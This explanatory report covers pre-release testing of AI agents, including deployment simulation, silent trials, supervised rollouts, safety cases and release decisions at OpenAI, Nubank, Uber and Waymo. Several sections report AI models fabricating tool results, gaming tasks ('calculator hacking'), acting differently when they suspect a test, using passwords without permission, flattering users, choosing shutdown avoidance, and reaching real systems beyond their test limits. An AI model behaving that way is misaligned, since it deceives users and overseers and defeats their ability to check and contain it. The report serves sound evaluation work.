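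In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts for the riskiest instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have led the model to choose the harmful action, but in those cases the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points.

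The method assumes that later messages come from the same source as the test messages and that only their number changes. It does not account for attackers who learn from each refusal. The forecast relies on only ten scores, so a different sample can change it considerably, and Jones and colleagues do not give margins of error. They tested the method on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of messages remain unproven.

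The shop would gain little from using this forecast on its refund agent. A single pass through the model doesn't give the probability of a wrong payment after several steps, so the shop would have to run the agent repeatedly. Running 1,000 messages 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, over three times as many as the direct test. The forecast could also miss a fault that occurs every time on an unusual kind of message. For example, if the agent always misreads amounts in Japanese yen but no test message involves yen, the scores won't reflect the problem.

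### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses a different weakness of ordinary tests, whose messages often differ from what people actually write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
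2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and record the counts as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same counting procedure to real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They studied four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories concerned content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Another language model counted the cases of misbehaviour.

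The forecasts are based on past conversations of users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, excluding business accounts and any conversation with an attached file. They therefore apply best to that part of ChatGPT's traffic.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, they improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, so not all of the final forecasts preceded the release. They looked at the outcomes on 21 April. For the earlier models, they applied the method retrospectively.

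### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's simulation method is best known for how often it correctly predicted whether a category of misbehavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with a set of difficult prompts, drawn from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three launches, categories covered by both methods became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

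Thirteen cases is a small sample, and only four came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four of those cases and the prompts in two. Three of the prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer to any prompt, so the prompts could not show a change in either direction. When Williams and colleagues included the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

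Forecasting the actual rate is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better or worse than that:

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
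|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating something that its own reasoning treated as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which nobody could have predicted from the previous model's rate. But for the last behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, it predicted a fall when the rate rose, and its estimate was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

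The simulation's forecasts were better than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score, which measured how well each forecast fitted the observed counts, was no better (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure but omits this comparison.

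The result is less damaging than it sounds, because a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change. A developer that assumes the old rate still holds will get no warning of a new problem. But if the simulation predicts a large change in one category, the developer has to consider whether the prediction is an effect of the simulation itself.

To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If the simulation were perfect, the rates would match those in real use. The largest gaps remained, so they came more from differences between the simulation and the live product than from changes in what users wrote. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because OpenAI can fix those differences more easily than it can predict what users will write.

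Since then, OpenAI has used the method in routine releases. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety, forecast that replies with disallowed sexual content would rise from about 0.05% to 0.07%. Rates estimated by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers argue that safety tests should be forecasts that are scored after release.

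OpenAI also developed the method, chose the categories, ran the models and scored the results. Williams and colleagues reported their failures, including corrections that made their own results look worse, but nobody outside the company has repeated the study on the same private data. The same model labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so if it missed half the lies in each, the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was twice the forecast.

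The categories leave out many ordinary mistakes. A false statement counts as fabrication only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is untrue, so an honest mistake about a date isn't counted. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well a simulation would forecast the shop's wrong refunds. The shop's job is easier in one respect, because its policy determines the correct refund and a clerk can check it.

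### Replaying the work of agents

Unlike a chatbot, which only replies with text, an agent can change records or send money during a test, so the shop needs to test it on copies of its payment system and order database. The copy of the payment system must send no money. The copy of the database must show the orders as they stood when each customer wrote. If the test used today's database, the agent would find that the shop had already refunded the order and would correctly refuse to pay again.

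Williams and colleagues tried a similar approach on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to an agent, using a second language model to simulate the agent's tools. They asked another model to tell the real run from the simulated one. At first, it picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original files, the original run, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

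The main ChatGPT study replayed only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may not hold for refunds, because a customer who is refused often argues, and the saved conversation contains the customer's answer to a clerk rather than to the agent.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they detect a test, which makes the measured failure rate misleading. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In each group of ordinary tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

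That experiment shows what the model can recognise when asked. The researchers also read its written reasoning to see whether it mentioned being tested without a prompt to do so. In tests of whether the model would deceive or cheat, it did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Newer models may still suspect a test when it replays real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. Written reasoning gives only a minimum, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

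In the same simulation, an automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission. The difference remained when OpenAI left out every task on which either model seemed to suspect a test, so suspicion that the models wrote down does not explain it. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra separately, found signs that Astra suspected a test in 41% to 51% of runs, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

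Recognising a test probably matters less for errors of skill, such as misreading an amount, because a model that can't do a task will fail at it in tests too. It matters more for rules that an agent could follow or ignore, such as checking a customer's identity. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using real messages and realistic records, and by removing clues such as a customer called Test User.

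### New products and new users

All of these methods work best when the future resembles the past. Deployment simulation needs conversations from an earlier version of the product, and Williams and colleagues warn that new tools, world events or seasonal changes can make old conversations a poor guide. They measured part of this effect by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The old conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, somewhat better than chance.

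That is useful for outside testers who have no access to a company's private data. But WildChat consists of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, so the result does not show that data from one kind of product can predict failures in another. A shop with no previous agent could replay messages that customers sent to its clerks to test whether the agent can handle those requests. The replay would not show how customers would write to a machine or respond to its replies. Simulated customers, or a silent trial in which the agent's decisions on live requests have no effect, could provide some evidence of that.

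Replaying old conversations is not enough to measure rare failures, even for an established product. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers can improve the odds by including more of the conversations that seem risky, then correct for this when they calculate the overall rate. This only helps if the old data contains that kind of conversation.

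A developer could use Jones and colleagues' method to estimate from a small trial what will happen when a million people use the product, provided those people are similar to the trial's users. The forecast does not apply if the trial's users were staff and the later ones are strangers looking for free money.

The rule of three has the same limitation, but the shop can calculate how much a change in its customers would affect the failure rate. Suppose the agent fails severely on 1 in 100,000 honest requests and 1 in 500 dishonest ones. If 1% of requests are dishonest, the overall rate is about 1 in 33,000, well within the limit. If 5% are dishonest, the rate is about 1 in 9,100, which is over the limit even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop can learn from old messages how many customers tried to cheat its clerks, but not how many more will try once they hear that a machine approves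 the refunds.

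## Trials in real settings and the harm they can cause

The shop eventually has to let some customers use the agent to find out how they treat a machine that approves refunds. That puts real money at risk, so the shop should first learn what it can from trials that can't hurt anyone. Each later trial gives the agent more freedom and affects more people.

### Four stages between the laboratory and full use

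| Stage | What it adds | Who could be harmed | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers and imitation tools | Whole conversations, in which the customer reacts to the agent | Nobody | The new version does worse than the old one on a measure chosen in advance |
| Silent trial: the agent decides on live requests, but nobody acts on its decisions | Today's requests, with the records as they stand at that moment | Nobody directly, although the agent reads customers' data | Too many severe errors, missing records or slow decisions |
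| Supervised trial: a clerk approves each decision | Real customers' replies to the agent, and clerks' success in noticing its mistakes | Customers in the trial and the shop, when a clerk misses an error | A severe failure reaches a customer, or clerks catch fewer errors than the shop assumed |
| Limited release: the agent acts alone for a small share of customers | Results without a clerk, including attempts at fraud | Those customers and the shop | More severe failures than the limit allows, or more complaints than clerks receive |

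Before each stage begins, the shop should write down the reasons for stopping it and name the person who can do so. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) is a plan for introducing AI into hospitals, with preset criteria and named owners at every step and a procedure for returning to the previous arrangement. Under that plan, a successful silent trial does not by itself justify letting a system influence patients' care.

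### Simulated customers at Nubank

Nubank, a digital bank whose largest business is in Brazil, uses AI agents to answer customers' questions about their bank cards. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests new versions of these agents on simulated customers. A language model plays each customer and replies to the agent. When the agent uses a tool, for example to look up a delivery or order a replacement card, the simulator intercepts the request and makes up a result in the right format. It keeps these results consistent within a conversation, so a card that was in the post at the first look-up should still be in the post at the second.

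For each change, the team states what it expects to improve and sets the criterion for passing. It runs the current and new versions under the same simulated conditions and scores both with the same automatic graders. If the new version passes, it can go on to a live A/B test, in which some real customers get the new version and others get the current one.

The simulation caught faulty tool calls and a model set-up that lacked the software to read the model's tool requests. It also caught changes that made an agent worse. The first version of a new agent for managing cards passed 22.4% of simulated conversations to human staff unnecessarily. Three of the four revisions, including two manual rewrites of the agent's instructions, raised that share to between 28.8% and 34.0%. The other revision cut it to 16.0%.

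In a live test, the share of customers who completed their business without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with its predecessor. A satisfaction score (the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not) rose by almost 37 points. Alcobaça and colleagues credit the simulation, but the new agent also handled a wider range of requests, so the comparison can't isolate what the simulation contributed. Their claim that simulation made development 4.8 times faster has the same problem, because the two development times, 21.2 and 4.4 days per version, come from different agents.

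The team then ran over 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which were cheap to test. Trying all 29 on real customers would have been slow and would have exposed many customers to bad versions. The chosen model failed to retrieve the right status information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use, and the team reduced those failures by improving the model's instructions. In a second live test, the chosen model raised the share of customers who didn't need help from a person by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not clearly change.

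The simulated customers were not very realistic. They typically wrote 111 words in a conversation, while real customers wrote 19. Seven of the bank's specialists read a mixture of real and simulated conversations and correctly labelled 77 out of 100. The messages an agent misunderstands are often short and vague, so wordy simulated customers may make the agent's job look easier than it is. Simulated patients also did better than real ones in Bean, Payne and colleagues' medical study.

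The ranking matters more than the wording when deciding which version to release. Alcobaça and colleagues compared simulated and real scores for four versions of the older agent and found a correlation of 0.74. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. Four versions are too few to establish much, because two unrelated sets of four numbers will show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, a language model instructed to act as a customer, gave its lowest ranking to the version with the best real score. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator that did better. The live tests are therefore stronger evidence that the chosen versions worked.

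Testing with imitation tools also leaves the real ones untested. Alcobaça and colleagues list four things such tests miss: how the bank's own systems behave, how long they take, what changes they store permanently, and what side effects they have. For example, a test with an imitation payment system that always answers at once cannot show whether the agent pays twice when a confirmation is slow.

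The shop would also need different measures from Nubank's, including a separate count of wrong refunds. An agent that approved every claim would please customers and seldom need a clerk, so it would score very well on both satisfaction and self-service.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, developers freeze the system and run it on live cases in the setting where they intend to use it, without showing staff the results. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, argues that these trials can find failures that tests on old data would miss or barely detect.

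One reason is that old records are often more complete than live ones. Suppose the shop's delivery company uploads its records overnight. In a copy of last month's data, every parcel has a delivery record. But when a customer complains at noon about a parcel that arrived broken at ten, the shop has no record of the delivery yet, and the agent may refuse the claim. The shop could reproduce this in a replay if it knew when each record arrived, but a silent trial will reveal the problem even if nobody anticipated it.

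*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical systems, recommends using this stage to measure missing data, changes in the data over time, delays, and how often the system raises an alert. The shop's equivalent of an alert is a case that the agent hands to a clerk. Clerks who can handle an average of 200 handovers a day might still fall behind if 150 arrive on Monday morning.

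A chatbot is harder to test silently because somebody has to ask it questions. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how researchers at Singapore General Hospital dealt with this. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery as usual, consulting a senior doctor when necessary. They could put the question to the chatbot and compare its advice only after finalising a decision. The chatbot therefore could not influence that decision, and the researchers still got questions from the people who would use it. But a doctor who has already settled a case may ask a clearer question than one who is still unsure.

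Researchers also need to establish the right answer for each live case, and what staff did is an imperfect guide. *The silent trial*, a study of a model that detects blocked kidneys on ultrasound, counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, but acknowledges that surgery also depends on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement. In the shop's trial, a second clerk should review the cases where the agent and the first clerk disagree. The second clerk should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, since both may have misread the policy.

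Silent trials are becoming more common in medicine, but their quality varies. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes what is probably the same review, led by the university's researchers. They found that hospitals ran the trials in very different ways and that there were no formal guidelines. Some trials reported technical scores of little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. A hospital may therefore have learned very little from a silent trial it says it has run.

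*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found that researchers had hardly ever tested the newest kinds of system, which are generative or partly autonomous, on new patients. Most experience with these trials therefore comes from systems that classify images or predict risks, rather than from agents that write replies and take actions.

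Even a thorough silent trial can't measure how people respond to a system. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial cannot directly show whether a system saves pathologists any work. *TRIAGE*, another review, warns of two effects that appear only when staff see the output: alert fatigue, in which people start ignoring frequent warnings, and automation bias, in which they accept a machine's answer too readily. A silent trial of the refund agent likewise can't show how customers would respond to the agent, because they are still replying to a clerk, as in a replay of old conversations.

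### Google's eye screening in Thailand

An early trial in Thai clinics showed that an accurate system can still run into many problems in use. Google had developed a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and in laboratory tests it had performed about as well as specialists. In 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google described what happened when nurses at the clinics used it with patients.

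The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs because they were not clear enough to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, which lowers image quality. A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. The clinics also had to send each photograph over the internet for grading, and slow connections kept patients waiting.

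Refusing unclear photographs protected the system's accuracy, since a guess could have missed disease. But the laboratory score covered only photographs the system could grade. If a system is right about 95% of gradable photographs but rejects 20% of all photographs, it gives a correct result to only 76% of patients (0.8 × 95%). The shop should count the agent's handovers in the same way, and measure how long customers wait after a handover.

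Google's researchers and Thai doctors later ran a larger trial in the country's national screening programme, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 that the system detected sight-threatening disease about as accurately as retina specialists. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the system as ARDA, made by Verily, Google's sister company. The review found a trial in which the system's results could affect care, and tests of its accuracy in four countries, but no published evidence from after it went on the market. The later work is good evidence that the system can succeed in organised screening, but it doesn't show how well the system works in ordinary clinics with poor rooms and internet connections.

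### Supervised trials and limited releases

A supervised trial tests the person and the system together. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* summarises DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early trials of medical AI. The guideline recommends recording how easy the system is to use, how it fits into the work, how much staff trust it, how it fails and what unexpected effects it has. For the refund agent, the most important result is the share of wrong refunds that clerks catch.

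The shop also needs to decide how many severe failures should end the trial. If it plans to let the agent work alone later, it should count the wrong refunds that the agent proposes, including those a clerk stops. In a trial of 2,000 requests, an agent exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would have about an 18% chance of proposing at least one severe wrong refund, but only about a 2% chance of proposing two or more. So the first is a reason to pause and investigate, and a second is a reason to end the trial.

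A supervised trial is usually too small to replace the test of 30,000 requests. In a trial of 2,000 requests, an agent that failed ten times as often as the limit allows would still have a 41% chance of fewer than two severe failures. A trial is better at finding problems with how people behave, such as a clerk who approves everything in the afternoon.

In a limited release, the shop could send a random 5% of requests, or 2,500 a month, to the agent and the rest to clerks. Random assignment matters because customers who choose the agent may have simpler claims. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence for a system that helps doctors choose heart drugs, with a randomized comparison only after a silent trial and a small trial with clinicians. At this stage, the shop should also cap the agent's total daily payouts.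 With a cap of $3,000, a trick that spreads online overnight could cost the shop no more than that before somebody reads the morning report.

Patients in a clinical trial usually have to give their consent. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* examined the consent documents of 114 trials of medical AI and rated 62 trials low risk, 49 medium and 3 high. A shop that tries out an AI agent can tell customers that they are dealing with one and let them ask for a clerk, but developers who test a machine in public can't get consent from everyone it might hurt.

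### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise the trial and take over in an emergency.

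The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of Herzberg in her last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, later alternating with unknown object | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
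| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking steadily across the road. It instead treated her as stationary or, when it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic.

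A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could still have saved her. The software classified her as a bicycle at that point but failed to predict that she would enter the car's lane. By the NTSB's figures, the car was then nearly 50 metres away. At about 45 mph, it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid Herzberg within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software did not warn the operator during that second. Afterwards, since full braking could not prevent the collision, the design called only for an alarm and a gradual slowdown.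 It did not include hard braking to make an unavoidable impact less severe, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator was the main safeguard, and she wasn't watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and five of the last six seconds before the crash, looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet, but its records showed no activity at the time. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the collision.

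Uber had removed other safeguards before the crash. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

The company also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Uber's engineers got the two systems to work together after the crash, so they could have solved the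 conflict earlier.

Uber's supervision of its operators was also weak. Cameras recorded them, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Its self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

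The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Calling Uber's failures contributing factors can make its part look smaller than it was. People tend to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so Uber was testing software that could not handle a common event and relying on one person to notice every time. Even if the operator had reacted perfectly whenever she looked up, she would still have missed many of the hazards that arose while she looked down.

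The shop makes the same kind of assumption when it counts on a clerk to catch 80% of wrong refunds. It can check that figure every week. A second safeguard, such as a payment system that blocks any refund larger than the purchase price, will still work when the clerk is distracted.

Uber stopped its road tests the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two employees in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The new software braked in an emergency without a delay, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 version of the software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided the collision.

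Uber would have lost far less by making these changes before the trial than after it. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply for permission to test, with a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review each application. It also recommended that the federal road safety regulator require and evaluate safety reports, which had been voluntary. Outside reviewers might have asked why a car that could not predict a pedestrian's path needed to travel at 45 mph.

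### Models under test that reached real systems

Software can also cause harm during tests that should never affect the outside world. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations' systems because people had misconfigured the test environments meant to contain them.

These incidents can be read as failures of reliability. Staying within the limits of a task is part of doing it well, and a reliable agent should do so even when its surroundings differ from what the testers described. A model that stays within the limits when the environment has no way out, but follows a connection somebody left open by mistake, lacks robustness because its good behaviour depended on the test conditions. Testers could look for this by putting a deliberate gap in a sealed environment, with only an imitation of an outside system behind it.

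The other reading is that these incidents are closer to the Repository's category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, since the models had ample skill. The rough test of whether more skill at the stated task would help also supports this reading, because a more skilled model might just cross the boundary more effectively.

The best explanation depends on what the model had been told and what it could detect. If its instructions said everything it could reach was part of the exercise, and nothing suggested otherwise, the mistake was mainly the testers'. If the model missed clear signs that a system was real, it lacked a skill it needed. If it recognised that the system was real and off limits but carried on, lack of skill is a poor explanation. Investigators can look for partial evidence in the model's actions and written reasoning.

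The testers' part of the problem is easier to fix, and it can cause harm even when a model makes no mistakes. Suppose the shop replays 30,000 old refund requests and somebody has left the password for the real payment system in the test copy. If the agent correctly approves half of the requests, at an average of $40, the shop will pay out $600,000 in refunds a second time. The test environment should hold only passwords that cannot move money, and should have no connection to the live system. Before the first run, a staff member can try to send one cent from it and confirm that the payment fails.

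## Deciding on release and checking that fixes work

After the trials, the shop has to decide whether to release the agent as it stands, release it under narrower operating conditions, have a person approve some of its actions, or withhold it. Each choice needs different evidence, and the shop needs new evidence whenever it changes the agent.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have written them for decades. A safety case has a main claim, several smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each smaller claim. It also lists its assumptions, so that a critic can see where the argument might fail.

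Suppose the refund agent handles 180 of 200 test requests correctly (90%) and completes a separate test of 5,000 requests without a severe failure. By the rule of three, the second result shows only that severe failures are probably rarer than 1 in 1,667. At 50,000 requests a month, the agent could still make up to 30 wrong refunds above $500, and the shop's limit is five. The agent may be much better than that, but the shop doesn't have enough evidence to let it work unattended.

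The case is stronger if a clerk approves every refund above $500:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes few wrong large refunds | No severe failure in 5,000 requests | At most about 30 a month |
| Clerks stop most of them | Clerks caught 92 of 100 wrong refunds that the shop added to their queue | A catch rate of at least 85% |
| No large refund avoids the queue | The payment system held all the test payments above $500, including split ones | The agent cannot get round the clerks in the ways tested |

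Together, these claims imply that at most 4.5 wrong large refunds a month (15% of 30) would reach customers, which is just within the limit. Both figures come from the cautious ends of their ranges, so the true number is probably lower. But if the clerks caught only 80%, up to six a month could reach customers and the argument would fail.

Having a clerk approve large refunds does not prevent small mistakes, so the shop also has to examine the 20 failures behind the 90% score. Its limits allow about 1.1% of requests to end in a wrong refund or refusal. Suppose the agent needlessly passed 18 of the 20 cases to a clerk and, in the other two, paid small refunds that the policy did not allow. The needless handovers would give clerks about 4,500 extra cases a month, but no customer would lose money. The two wrong payments are 1% of the test, exactly the limit for minor failures. If all 20 had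 been wrong payments or refusals, the agent would make about 5,000 such mistakes a month and would not be fit for release even if a clerk approved large refunds.

A test of 200 requests is also too small to show that moderate failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. The shop could start with a limited release of 3,000 requests in which clerks check every payment or refusal of $50 or more. If they find no mistakes, the shop can raise the threshold for approval to $500. These requests can also count towards the 30,000 clean requests that unattended use would require, if the shop planned this in advance and counts wrong refunds that clerks stop as failures.

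Narrowing the operating conditions would help less here. If the shop limited the agent to English, its success rate would rise to 93%. But only about 4,500 of the 5,000 clean requests were in English, so the upper limit on the rate of severe failures would rise to 1 in 1,500. With 45,000 English requests a month, the agent could still issue up to 30 wrong large refunds. Narrowing works best when most failures happen under the excluded conditions.

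The people who write a safety case often want the system released, which can turn the document into a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that a plane with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The shop should therefore have someone with no stake in the launch look for ways each smaller claim could be false.

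### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, despite a warning from some of its testers. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

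OpenAI had run automated tests of skill and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

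The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it also depended on what users liked. A more direct test would show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its opinions.

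OpenAI first revised the model's instructions, then restored the previous version of the model over about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results were good. The second promise matters more for faults that nobody has thought to measure. The shop could similarly delay a release if two experienced clerks object, until somebody has turned their objection into a test.

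In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Requiring human approval for an agent's actions is a weak remedy for this fault, since an agent that exceeds its permissions may also act without asking. Withholding a model makes sense when its fault could defeat the safeguard. Outsiders would need to know the model's failure rate and the highest rate OpenAI would accept to judge how close the decision was.

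### Waymo's school-bus fix

Fixing a fault means releasing a new version, which can also fail. Waymo's recalls of its driverless taxis are a well-documented example because manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

In Texas, drivers must stop and wait while a school bus loads or unloads children. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too soon. Waymo explained the fault in the recall form it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off while the stop arm was still out.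 The fault occurred only when the old feature and the new prediction method were combined, so a test of either one alone could have missed it.

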